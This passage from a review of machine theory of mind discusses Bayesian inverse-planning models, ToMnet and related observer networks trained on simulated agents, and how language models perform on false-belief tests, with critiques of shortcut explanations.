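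The motion cues, however, predicted people's ratings of *beliefs* about as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues note that the cue-based predictions mostly fall into two clusters with little variation within each, whereas people's ratings are more finely graded. The cue weights also had to be refitted for each experiment, 10 in the first and 48 in the second, while the full model kept its structure and needed only a new setting for β. Still, the belief ratings alone would not show that people reason about a planner. The evidence for that is that one model accounts for desires, beliefs and hidden carts together.

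The desire result is also a little weaker than 0.91 suggests. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and returns". People's desire ratings hardly varied within a type, and once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios barely correlated with them (0.07). For beliefs, the correlation was 0.28. So the model mostly explains why people treat the seven types differently, though it also predicts, to some extent, how a building's exact shape affects judgements about belief.

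The 2011 paper had reported similar correlations, 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, but probably from the same participants. Both papers describe 17 people, 6 women and 11 men, one of whom was excluded for misunderstanding the instructions, and both began with 78 scenarios. The earlier analysis left out the paths that stopped halfway, because many participants had found them confusing, and the later one included them. The earlier paper also tested a model in which the agent has beliefs but never revises them after looking, and its correlations were only 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs. People's judgements therefore seem to depend on what the student learns along the way as well as on what he believed when he set out.

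### What success shows when the concept is built in

The designers of these programs built in the idea that people act on their beliefs and desires. Baker and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that they had given their models facts that the participants weren't told, including the cost of each step to the agent and that agents tend to choose actions by their expected value. They argued that people bring such knowledge to any task of this kind, and called for experiments to test this assumption. The close match with human judgements therefore shows that the concept of a reason is useful for reaching the conclusions people reach. It doesn't show whether a machine can learn the concept, which is the question ToMnet raises.

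A partial answer to this objection is that the designers specified a general principle, not the model's individual judgements. For example, both people and the 2017 model draw weaker conclusions about the student's tastes when he finds the far spot empty than when he finds a truck there and rejects it. Nobody programmed this pattern into the model.

Whether a system uses a concept is also a separate question from how it acquired the concept. A pocket calculator never learned to multiply from examples, but it does multiply. The food-truck program's code shows that it can combine any belief on its list with any desire, that it uses one planner for both prediction and interpretation, and that changing the agent's belief changes the predicted action. It therefore passes the tests of combination, two-way use and causal role by design. The logical problem also has less force here than with chimpanzees.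 In the program, belief is more than a line of sight, because two students with the same view but different prior expectations will act differently. It is also more than registration, the simpler state that Butterfill and Apperly described, because the student expects the Mexican truck in a spot where he hasn't encountered it.

The program does badly on transfer, however, because its concept covers very little. It can attribute to the student only beliefs about which truck is where. If a friend phoned the student to say where the Mexican truck was, the program could not use that fact until somebody added phone calls to it. Baker and colleagues leave open whether such models could represent the belief of a man who thinks the evening star is more beautiful than the morning star, although the two are the same planet.

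The program can also find only reasons that its designers listed. If its list of goals includes food but not silence, it will infer that the person at the fridge is hungry, even if he opened the door because of the alarm. Some actions fit no reason on the list. In five of the 78 food-truck scenarios, the student took a detour that made no sense under any combination of beliefs and desires in the model. People still rated these scenarios, but the 2017 analysis left them out. The 2011 analysis kept those with complete paths, and they produced most of the largest errors.

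Matching people's answers also doesn't show that a model reaches them the way people do, as Hu and colleagues stressed. Baker and colleagues say they are describing *what* people compute. Their program considers every combination of belief and desire at once, which would be impractical in a richer world. They suggest that people might first infer the desires from the whole path and then use these to work out the initial belief.

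### Agents who do not plan far ahead

The softmax rule treats every mistake as a random slip, but people often make mistakes because they haven't thought far enough ahead. Suppose somebody wants a gem behind a locked door, walks up to the door, notices the lock and goes back for the key, wasting ten steps. With β at 1 and two routes to choose from, the softmax rule gives the wasteful route a probability of 1 / (1 + e¹⁰), or about 1 in 22,000. An observer model that assumes a nearly perfect planner will infer that the person wanted something else.

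In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) replaced the perfect planner with one that searches a limited distance ahead, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. The observer infers the agent's goal together with the partial plans it has probably made. It can therefore attribute a walk to a locked door to short foresight, and recognise a goal that the agent is failing to reach. In their experiments, this method inferred goals from paths with failures and backtracking more accurately than earlier Bayesian methods. It partly answers the complaint by Mao and colleagues that the usual models neglect cognitive limits, though the designer still has to specify what form the limits take.

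A different mismatch arises if people overestimate each other's rationality. Baker and colleagues suggest that walking to food may be an old enough activity that people plan it well, and that observers may wrongly assume equally good planning in other situations. In that case, an inverse planner that assumes perfect planning could describe people's judgements correctly but not their behaviour. A machine meant to understand people, not just agree with their opinions of one another, would need the more limited planner.

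### Inference from text and sentences about belief

The early models need a map with exact coordinates, whereas people can infer a goal from a short description. Ying and colleagues (2023) addressed this with the Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE). A language model translates a description of the agent, its actions and its surroundings into code, and an inverse planner uses the code to calculate how likely each goal is. They found that NIPE matched people's judgements better than a language model alone.

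Separating translation from planning makes it easier to see where an error comes from. If NIPE misses the word "locked" in a description, the mistake is in the translation, and the planner may still reason correctly from the wrong facts. When a language model answers directly, it is hard to tell a misreading from a reasoning error. The translation step may also draw on what a language model already knows about people, so the planner may not do all the social reasoning.

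People also describe one another's beliefs in words and can judge whether those descriptions are right. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) models how they do so. Participants watched an agent look for keys hidden in boxes in a maze and rated statements about what it believed.

The model first uses a language model to translate each statement into a formula about probabilities. "The player believes the red key is in box 2" becomes the claim that the player assigns box 2 a probability above some threshold. "The player knows" also requires the key to be there, and "thinks box 2 more likely than box 1" compares two of the player's probabilities. An inverse planner then infers which beliefs the player may have from the player's movements. The model's rating for the statement is the probability that the formula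 is true of the player's beliefs.

In the example with objects A and B, the observer that was 95 per cent sure the agent believes A is on the left would rate the statement "the agent believes A is on the left" at 0.95. After the unseen swap, that rating would stay the same, but the rating for "the agent knows A is on the left" would be close to zero because A is no longer there. A model that checked statements only against the facts could not distinguish between the two.

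Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported that their model closely followed people's ratings across many kinds of statement, including ones that attribute a false belief. It did so better than simplified versions of itself and language models that also received images, such as GPT-4o. The account connects what people say about beliefs with what they infer from actions, since the same inferred state explains the player's route and makes the sentence true or false. The planner supplies this state, and the language model only translates the sentence.

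### Letting a language model build the model

Each of these programs still needs a person to decide which mental states matter for a given question. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make that decision as well. Given a story and a question, it extracts the events and proposes a model containing only the mental states that seem necessary. The language model generates a few possible values for each state and estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely a person with a particular goal and belief is to act in a certain way. The program combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental state or includes an earlier event, then recalculates.

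In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then nibbles the petals without her knowledge, and she starts using the roses in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM's initial model includes the state of the roses, what she observes and what she believes. The story doesn't say whether she looked again, so the model gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes they are fresh. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she believed were damaged, so her using them is evidence that she believes they are fresh.

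To determine whether to stop, AutoToM computes how certain the answer is and subtracts a small penalty for each mental state in the model. In Kavya's story, the initial model falls just short of the required score. It would have passed if its answer had been about 64 per cent certain. Because the score does not take accuracy into account, a model can pass with a confident but wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions about goals and beliefs, some of which ask what one person thinks another person thinks. Its first version averaged 80.9 per cent correct, while GPT-4o, the language model inside it, averaged 63.4 per cent on its own. A version in which people had specified the mental states by hand reached 82.7 per cent, so AutoToM did almost as well when it chose them itself.

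These scores measure how often a model's answers match an answer key, whereas the food-truck correlations measure how closely a model follows people's degrees of confidence. The 17.5-point gain from the added structure was measured on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so it doesn't show what newer models need. GPT-4o may already have been able to reason that people act on beliefs and desires, but done so unreliably in long or complicated stories. Some of the gain may also come simply from making many calls to the language model and breaking a question into smaller ones.

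AutoToM is also given the concept of belief. It selects from a list of variables (goals, beliefs, observations and one agent's model of another), and its designers took both the list and the permitted causal links from earlier decision models. The objection about built-in concepts is therefore weaker than before but still applies. The language model has learned from text how likely a florist is to use roses she thinks are damaged, but the designers decided that belief and goal should jointly determine the action.

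*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on that link from belief and goal to action. It used MMToM-QA, a test with 134 videos of a person searching for things in a simulated home and 600 questions about the person's goals and beliefs. To compare two candidate explanations, the planner calculates the probability of the person's action under each one at every step, then adds up the logarithms of the ratios. The probabilities come from a language model instead of the softmax rule.

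Very large language models contain broad knowledge about the world but are awkward to train for this job, so the planner gets its specialised knowledge from a small model. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model on data from 1,000 simulated videos labelled with states, goals, beliefs and actions. They then multiplied the large model's probability for each action by the small model's probability after training divided by its probability before training. If training doubles the small model's probability for "walk to the cabinet", for example, the planner doubles the large model's probability for that action, then rescales the probabilities of all the actions so that they add up to 1.

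With a large model of 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), the planner answered 81.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 76.7 per cent for the best earlier method and 93.0 per cent for people. Without the small model's guidance, the same planner and large model scored 69.4 per cent. The guidance helped more with questions about goals, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 77.1 per cent, than with questions about beliefs, where it rose from 82.0 to 87.1 per cent. The observer therefore needs good estimates of what people with particular goals and beliefs will do, as well as a Bayesian framework.

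Zhang and colleagues then moved the questions to five settings that the small model had not seen in training, including outer space, ancient Egypt and a medieval castle. Its accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent, but the new settings may not have been a demanding test of transfer. An unguided model with 70 billion parameters and no special training scored 66.6 per cent in the original apartment and between 68 and 70 per cent in the new settings, so the change of setting did not make the questions harder for that model either.

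## Observer networks trained on simulated agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer network, ToMnet, on simulated agents. Unlike the designers of an inverse planner, they did not specify how beliefs and desires lead to action. They also gave ToMnet no information about what the agents wanted, how far the agents could see or which agent was which.

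### The parts of ToMnet

In each round of training, the researchers pick an agent and let it act in several randomly generated gridworlds. ToMnet receives records of a few of these past episodes, the opening steps of a new episode, and the state of the new gridworld at the moment when it has to make a prediction. Three networks divide the work:

- **The character net** receives the past episodes. It turns each one into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The result, the *character embedding*, has between two and eight numbers and can store lasting facts about the agent, such as its favourite object.
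- **The mental state net** receives the steps of the current episode so far, along with the character embedding. It produces a much larger array, with 32 numbers for each of the 121 squares, which can store what changes during an episode.
- **The prediction net** receives both embeddings and the current state of the gridworld. It outputs a probability for each possible action, a probability that the agent will end up consuming each object, and a map of the squares where the agent will probably spend its time.

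The designers named each part for what they hoped it would do. Training rewards only accurate predictions, so the mental state net could just as well store the agent's recent route as its beliefs.

ToMnet is given a different agent in every round, so it can't succeed by memorising one. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, come to encode what the agents have in common, which amounts to a prior over agents. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the embeddings provide a quick estimate of each new agent. This approach, training a system on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one, is called *meta-learning*.

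### Agents that act at random

Rabinowitz and colleagues began with agents that ignore their surroundings. Each agent has fixed probabilities of moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. The researchers drew these five probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of probabilities that add up to 1. A number α (alpha) controls how uneven the lists are. With α at 0.01, nearly every agent repeats a single action, which differs from agent to agent. With α at 3, most agents mix their actions.

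Before seeing a new agent act, an ideal observer gives each action a probability of 0.2. If α applies to each of the five actions, as is usual, then after one observation of an action Bayes' rule raises its probability to

(1 + α) / (1 + 5α)

After one observation of an action, the predicted probability that the agent will repeat it is about 0.96 when α is 0.01 and 0.25 when α is 3. After five observations, all of the same action, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.40. The same evidence therefore changes an observer's prediction much more when its prior favours repetitive agents.

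ToMnet learned to approximate these ideal predictions, and a network trained on one population did worse on another. When trained on a mixture of both, ToMnet also learned to infer which population an agent came from. In an equal mixture, an agent that takes the same action twice has a probability of about 0.79 of belonging to the repetitive population. The probability is about 0.05 for an agent that takes two different actions.

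Rabinowitz and colleagues say that none of this should be surprising, since earlier work had shown that networks can learn such inferences. The simulated agents have no beliefs or desires, and information about how they tend to behave is enough for ToMnet to predict them as well as anyone could.

### Goals, costs and habits

The next agents had goals. Each agent got nearly all its reward from one of the four coloured objects in its gridworld, and lost 0.01 for every step it took. The agents saw the whole grid and planned perfectly. After watching one past episode, ToMnet predicted which object an agent would head for in a new gridworld.

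Because the objects were in new places each time, a rule such as "this agent goes to the top left" would have failed. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun, 2024) describes a similar test that psychologists use with infants. A person repeatedly reaches for one of two toys, and the experimenter then swaps the toys. Infants tend to look longer if the person then reaches to the same place for the other toy, as though they had expected her to follow the first toy. ToMnet likewise predicted that an agent would go to the same object in its new place. When the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object ended up close together, even when ToMnet had been trained only to predict the next action.

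In another version, a fifth of the agents had a penalty of 0.5 per step. For them, the penalty for a three-step detour was 1.5, more than the reward for any object. For the others, it was 0.03. An agent that walks to the nearest object, a green one, may prefer green or may just have a high step penalty. ToMnet's predictions reflected this ambiguity. If an agent had gone a long way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from any starting point. If it had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whatever was nearby next time.

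An inverse planner would also weigh the value of an object against the effort of reaching it. But two rules about behaviour would work equally well here: agents that have made a detour for an object will do so again, and agents that took the nearest object will take the nearest one again. The bridge and barrier test from AGENT, described earlier, could help separate these possibilities because the kind of obstacle changes from training to test.

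Rabinowitz and colleagues then replaced the perfect planners with neural networks that had learned to act by trial and error. These agents earned the most reward by first reaching a subgoal, marked with a star, and then consuming their favourite object. Some agents were blind but had memory, and their only input was their own last action and reward. Others saw the five-by-five grid of squares around them but had no memory. The rest had both sight and memory.

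ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and was tested on another 120. Each group contained 30 separately trained networks in four versions. The researchers made the versions by swapping the object colours in a network's input, so that an agent trained to seek blue would seek pink, for example. The test agents were new individuals of the same three kinds as the training agents, so success shows that ToMnet can recognise and predict new members of a familiar population.

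The observer network recognised the different kinds of agent from past episodes alone. It predicted that blind agents would walk on until they hit a wall, that sighted agents without memory would take objects as they came across them, and that sighted agents with memory would explore and look for the subgoal. On test agents, a version without the character and mental state nets gave the agent's actual next action a geometric mean probability of about 0.33, calculated from the reported error. With both nets, the figure was 0.48. It fell to 0.30 when the researchers gave the prediction net the mental state embedding from a different case, and to 0.18 with the wrong character embedding, slightly below the 0.20 expected from guessing among five actions.

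Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version with a penalty on the amount of information in its embeddings, which forced it to keep only the most useful distinctions. The sighted agents without memory then fell into two clusters that the researchers hadn't known about. Agents in one cluster explored by keeping a wall on their right, and those in the other kept it on their left.

This is an advantage over inverse planning, which can find only the explanations that its designers listed. Mao and colleagues report that some researchers expect deep networks to capture irrational human behaviour for the same reason. However, following a wall is a habit. An agent without memory has no beliefs about the parts of the maze it has left behind, so it can't be following the wall because it thinks the object is round the next corner. The discovery shows how good ToMnet is at finding regularities in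 behaviour, and this ability makes its later success with false beliefs hard to interpret.

### Sally and Anne on a grid

For an agent to have a false belief, the world has to change without its noticing. Rabinowitz and colleagues arranged this with *swaps*. Whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, the four other objects instantly exchanged places with probability 0.1. An agent with a five-by-five window saw the change only if it affected squares within two steps of it. Otherwise its next action was the same as if no swap had happened.

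ToMnet was trained on 40 agents with sight and memory and tested on 40 others. Its input included the whole board and every swap, but not the agents' field of view.

In the version closest to the story of Sally and Anne, the researchers forced an agent to pass its favourite blue object and walk away from it to reach the subgoal. They then either swapped the objects or left them alone. Without a swap, the agent should turn back for the blue object. A longer path could put the object's old location out of the agent's sight. When the agent could see the swap, it became much less likely to turn back. When it couldn't, it turned back as often as when there was no swap, even though the blue object was no longer there. ToMnet predicted both patterns.

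The researchers designed these scenes by hand, so they also tested ToMnet on swaps in ordinary random mazes. They let agents walk to the subgoal, kept the episodes in which an agent passed its favourite object, and compared what happened next with and without a swap. ToMnet correctly predicted that nearby swaps would affect an agent's next step more than distant ones. It also predicted that agents who missed a swap would correct their course later.

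ToMnet did not learn a sharp boundary, though. Swaps out of view had no effect on the agents' next steps, but ToMnet predicted that distant swaps would have some effect. Soft predictions make sense when an observer is unsure how far an agent can see, but there is less reason for them here because every agent in this experiment had the same five-by-five window.

Another ToMnet was trained on a mixture of agents whose fields of view ranged from three by three to nine by nine squares. It had to infer from past behaviour how much each agent could see. It correctly predicted that a swap a few squares away would affect an agent with a wide view more than one with a narrow view.

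### Distance and visibility

Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that ToMnet had implicitly learned that agents act on their own representations of the world, even mistaken ones. The behavioural rule that agents react to nearby changes and ignore distant ones also accounts for much of the data. To explain the results for agents with different fields of view, the rule must also include a reaction distance for each agent, which an observer can estimate from the agent's past behaviour.

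An observer trained on many swaps could learn the rule from them, so Rabinowitz and colleagues trained another ToMnet on episodes without any. Tested on swaps, it made qualitatively the same predictions as the network trained with them, which they call their most surprising result. The new network had no examples of agents ignoring a distant swap, so it must have applied something it had learned in stable gridworlds.

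The network may still have learned a rule about behaviour. In a stable gridworld, objects that an agent has never come near have no effect on its next step. A network can therefore learn to give little weight to distant parts of the current board and rely more on the agent's surroundings and its route so far. Such a network will predict that a distant swap makes no difference. It may also learn that agents return to where they passed their favourite object, the same rule that was enough to predict Maxi and Sally. In that case, it will predict that the agent turns back to the old location.

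ToMnet watched only episodes without swaps, but the agents in this experiment had been trained in worlds with them. Their habits, such as how they searched, may therefore have partly reflected a world in which objects can move.

On a more generous interpretation, ToMnet keeps a record of which objects the agent has encountered and where, and uses that record instead of the current board. Such a record would resemble what Butterfill and Apperly call registration. Using it would be more than following a rule about distance, but it would not show that the network treats the agent as having a view of the world that can be wrong in other ways.

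The experiments lack a control that separates distance from visibility. An agent's view was a square window around it, so every change it missed was also far away. Researchers could use a screen to hide an object two squares from the agent and swap it while it is hidden, or let the agent see a distant swap through a gap. An observer that relies on distance would expect the agent to react to the hidden swap but not to the visible one. The logical problem would remain even if the observer gave the right answers, so it would help to add a condition in which the agent learns from a signal about a swap it could not see.

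The key-and-door experiment that Mao and colleagues describe in their review would need similar controls. In it, an agent looks for a red key to open a red door, and the doors change places. The question is again whether the agent will go to the old location.

### Predicting what agents report

ToMnet originally predicted only agents' behaviour, so Rabinowitz and colleagues added an output for what the agents believed. They first trained the agents to report, at every step, the probability that each object was on each of the 121 squares or absent. They then trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour.

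ToMnet predicted that the agent's report would change if a swap happened in view and stay the same if it happened out of view. It also predicted that agents with wider views would update their reports after more distant swaps. Its predictions again distinguished less sharply than they should have between swaps in view and swaps out of view.

This is the closest ToMnet comes to attributing a false belief, but there are two problems with treating it as evidence for a concept of belief. The first is that the researchers supplied the concept in the training labels. They chose the location of objects as the thing to report, and ToMnet learned to match those reports. Rabinowitz and colleagues accept that this method needs access to other agents' beliefs, which is rarely available in the real world, and that nobody can train a network on beliefs about every possible subject.

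The other problem is that the agents' reports did not cause their actions. Both came from the same internal memory through separate outputs, so deleting a report would leave the agent's next step unchanged. ToMnet similarly predicts belief and action in separate branches from shared layers, and it does not use the predicted belief to predict the action. A person who expects Sally to go to the basket *because* she thinks the marble is there connects the belief to the action. In ToMnet, that connection could exist only in the shared layers or the embeddings. The experiment with mismatched embeddings shows that predictions depend on the mental state embedding, but that embedding contains everything useful about the episode so far. To test whether the represented belief affects the predicted action, researchers would have to change only the part of the embedding that represents the object's believed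 location.

Some evidence suggests that ToMnet represents an agent's desires separately from what the agent can see. In the version with limited embeddings, some numbers in the embedding encoded an agent's field of view and others its favourite object, and the favourites were arranged in the same way whatever the field of view. That arrangement would make it easier to predict combinations missing from the training data. But the training data paired every favourite with every field of view, so the researchers did not test this. Nobody can give ToMnet an agent's belief, such as that the blue object is in the corner, and ask what the agent will do, which also limits how far two-way use can be tested.

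Another objection to ToMnet is the amount of training it needs. Mao and colleagues cite the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's calculation that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant learning this way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. This makes ToMnet implausible as an account of how infants learn, but it doesn't settle what ToMnet has learned, since a system that needs far more samples than an infant can still acquire the right concept.

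### Acting on what another agent can see

ToMnet only observes other agents, but Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a network that had to act on what another agent could see. They based the task on the experiments with dominant and subordinate chimpanzees. The network controlled the subordinate, which lost 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant could see and gained 1,000 for eating food that the dominant could not see. To choose correctly, the network had to combine the dominant's position and orientation with the position of the food.

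The best version observed its surroundings from its own position and moved relative to the direction it was facing. After 20 million training steps, it took the food in 93 per cent of the cases where this was safe and avoided it in 99 per cent of the cases where it wasn't.

The network could do this by learning to stay away from food in front of the dominant. Povinelli and Vonk proposed a very similar rule as an alternative explanation for the chimpanzees' behaviour. The rule fits the network even better, because its task had no obstacles that could block the dominant's view. The dominant also never moved, and the "punishment" was a number that depended on where the dominant was facing, so the network had no behaviour to predict or explain.

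The dominant agent served, in effect, as a directional cue, like an arrow. Gurney and colleagues mention an experiment with people that raises the same difficulty. Participants respond more quickly to a scene of dots when a figure in the scene faces all the dots the participants can see, which suggests that they track its perspective. But the same speed-up occurs when an arrow replaces the figure, so the effect may have little to do with minds.

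Psychologists call knowing *what* another person sees level 1 perspective-taking, and knowing *how* things look to that person level 2. Children and chimpanzees solve level 1 tasks without being trained on them. Labash and colleagues describe their network's ability as "level 0" because the network needed training on thousands of episodes of the same task.

The researchers also compared networks given different inputs. Some received a fixed map of the world and moved by compass direction, while others saw the world from their own point of view. The map helped when a network was trained only to judge whether the dominant could see the food. Accuracy passed 90 per cent after four rounds of training with the map, but reached only about 83 per cent after twenty rounds with the network's own point of view. But when the network also had to walk to the food, the version with a map and compass directions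 took safe food only 33 per cent of the time.

The researchers also used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Probes on three of the four versions reliably predicted whether the dominant saw the food, although only one version performed the task well. A network can therefore contain information about what another agent sees without making good use of it.

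Aru, Labash and colleagues later argued more generally in *Mind the gap* (2023) that deep networks can pass tests of theory of mind by finding shortcuts. Distance in the ToMnet experiments and the dominant's orientation here are both possible shortcuts. A shortcut gives the right answer whenever it coincides with the mental state, so adding test cases in which the two still coincide won't expose it.

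### Learning about others from oneself

Rabinowitz and colleagues suggested that people might learn about belief without other agents' belief reports, because they have some access to their own mental states, but thought such data might be biased. Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024) tested a simplified version of this idea in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*. Their system's planner searched for a target in a gridworld and kept an explicit probability for each place the target might be. The system recorded its own movements with these probabilities and used both to train a network that predicts the goals of others.

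This differs from simulation because the network learns a general link between behaviour and belief from its own case and then applies that link to every agent.

Bianco and colleagues compared two networks to test whether learning about beliefs helped to predict an agent's behaviour. Both predicted the agent's next action, next position and target, and one also had to predict the agent's beliefs. Three objects identical to the target served as distractors, so a guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. Across all cases, adding belief prediction raised the accuracy of target predictions by at most 1.9 percentage points. It helped more when the agent was still searching for a target it hadn't seen, raising accuracy from 51.1 to 58.2 per cent with 15 training maps. The largest gain, from 43.8 to 56.7 per cent with 120 training maps, came when the agent could see the target and three distractors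 stood in line with it.

Much of the overall benefit disappeared when there was a lot of training data. The predicted beliefs also had no direct influence on the predicted targets, since both were separate outputs of shared layers, as in ToMnet. Bianco and colleagues attribute the improvement to the additional task's effect on those layers during training. Their result supports the claim that information about beliefs is useful to a network with little training data, but it is weaker evidence that the network explains behaviour by belief. The agents were often uncertain where the target was, but none had seen it in one place and missed its move to another.

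The network also had to predict agents unlike itself. Accuracy fell as the observed planner's search became less thorough than that of the planner used in training, but in most cases the network that also predicted beliefs still did better than the one that did not. Slower agents were also harder to predict. A system that learns about minds from its own case therefore does not need others to be exactly like it, at least when they pursue the same kind of goal in the same kind of world.

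### Observers of people and teammates

Few of these networks have been applied to human behaviour. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) used 75 recordings of people playing a rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. Players had ten minutes to find and treat injured victims in a damaged building. Beeps indicated the kind of victim in a nearby room, but the researchers didn't tell every player what the beeps meant. The observer network had to predict which room or victim a player would go to next.

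Oguntola and colleagues saw that training everything at once, as in ToMnet, does not guarantee that the output of a "desire" network represents a desire. They therefore specified two of their model's three parts by hand. One was a set of rules that tracked what the player had seen and let old information fade. The other was a standard route-finding program that worked out which action would take a player with those beliefs towards a given place. Only the middle part, which predicted the player's intended destination from their beliefs, was a neural network.

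The recordings did not include the players' intentions, so the researchers had to produce training labels. They picked possible destinations for each belief state, used the route-finder to calculate the action each would lead to, and trained a second network to work back from belief and action to destination. They then ran this network on the human recordings and used its outputs to train the first network. This is inverse planning in which a network has learned the backward step. The design ensures that beliefs and intentions jointly determine the predicted action, but the drawback is that this relationship is built in rather than learned.

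The observer predicted 73 per cent of destinations correctly. When Oguntola and colleagues forced part of the network to organise its activity around ten named concepts, such as "critical victim in field of view", accuracy rose to 84 per cent. Three of the concepts represented what the player had been told about the beeps and the value of different victims. Without these three, accuracy was only 69 per cent. This is limited evidence that the observer needs to represent what players know, because the researchers supplied these labels from their own records of who had been told what, and the test set was only a fifth of the 75 recordings.

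*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) puts an extended ToMnet inside one of two agents that cooperate to cook and serve soup in a simulated kitchen. Unlike the original, this ToMnet receives only the agent's own partial view of the world. It predicts the teammate's next action and what the teammate values, and its embeddings guide a planner that generates possible plans for both agents. The agent replans if the world stops matching its current plan.

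The researchers defined seven roles, including a cook, a server and a follower who isn't interested in the task. They then compared teams whose planners had different information. Each soup served was worth 20 points.

| Information given to the planner | Average score with a known teammate | Average score with an unknown teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither its own role nor ToMnet's embeddings | 10.9 | 10.6 |
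| Its own role | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Its own role and ToMnet's embeddings | 23.5 | 12.5 |

A "known" teammate is one whose role the agent had seen in four earlier episodes. ToMnet's embeddings clearly helped with known teammates, although two agents trained specifically to work together still scored much higher, with 42.0 points. With an unknown teammate, the agent had to learn about its teammate during the game, and Sequeira and colleagues found no significant advantage from the embeddings.

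A shortage of observations may not be the whole explanation. In a separate test, ToMnet reached its best accuracy in predicting a teammate's next action after only about 40 steps of past behaviour, and the agent could collect up to 100 steps during the game. Predicting a teammate's next move seems to be a different problem from knowing how to work with that teammate. The kitchen experiment also did not directly test false belief, because ToMnet had to predict what teammates valued and did, and the researchers did not compare teammates who knew where things were with teammates who were mistaken.

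## False-belief stories put to language models, in standard and altered form

Unlike the observer networks, language models have learned from text that includes the stories of Maxi and Sally, many papers about those stories and much fiction in which a character is mistaken. Some researchers describe a scene to a model and ask what a character thinks or will do. Others give it an unfinished sentence, such as "She believes that the bag is full of", and record the probability the model assigns to each ending.

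### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. Models from before 2020 solved almost none of them. The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40 per cent, and a version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent. The newest model tested, davinci-003, solved 93 per cent, about the level of a nine-year-old, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology*.

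A model could score well on such tasks without considering anybody's beliefs. If every container is mislabelled and the label is always the right answer, the model only has to repeat the label. Kosinski's published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), added controls against this. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so that models could not have memorised them, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

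Each task has eight scenarios. In one, a character has a false belief, and in three closely matched controls the character's belief is true. A model that always repeats the label will fail a control in which the character knows what is really inside. The other four scenarios are reversed versions, in which, for example, the popcorn and the chocolate change places. A model that picks a word only because it is more likely than the other will fail some of these. A model solves a task only if it gets all eight scenarios right, so one that chose at random between two answers would solve about one task in 256.

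Under this rule, the June 2023 release of ChatGPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Davinci-003, which had scored 93 per cent in the earlier version, solved only 20 per cent. The all-or-nothing rule explains part of the drop, since a model with an independent 93 per cent chance of getting each scenario right would solve 56 per cent of the tasks. The rest suggests that davinci-003 had often given the right answer for the wrong reason.

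GPT-4's average combines a score of 90 per cent on the unexpected-contents tasks with one of only 60 per cent on the unexpected-transfer tasks, according to *LLMs Can Get Inside Your Head*, a news report on the work. Wellman and colleagues showed that children find the two equally hard, as one would expect if both depend on the same concept of belief. GPT-4 may have solved the two kinds of task in different ways, or it may have had a concept of belief but lost track of events in the transfer stories, which involve more people and places.

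Kosinski argued that either the standard tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models don't have it and psychologists need to re-examine the tests they use with children. Ullman restates this dilemma in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) and notes that Kosinski accepted the tests as valid.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) compare the problem with research on animals. Researchers in that field have traditionally followed Morgan's canon, a rule that they should prefer explanations that use simpler mental abilities. Pang and colleagues accept that the canon may lack justification, but they think it is also a mistake to overlook simple association. Researchers studying animals and children have gradually ruled out rival explanations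 and built a case from several kinds of evidence. Pang and colleagues want the same for language models, including tests that rule out associative learning.

### A wider battery of tests

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with people on five kinds of test: false belief, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories", which involve behaviour such as white lies and misdirection. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. About 50 people took each test, 250 in all, and follow-up experiments brought the number of human participants to 1,907.

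All three models did about as well as people on the false-belief tests, and both groups scored nearly perfectly. GPT-4 did better than people on the tests of irony, hints and strange stories, but much worse on faux pas.

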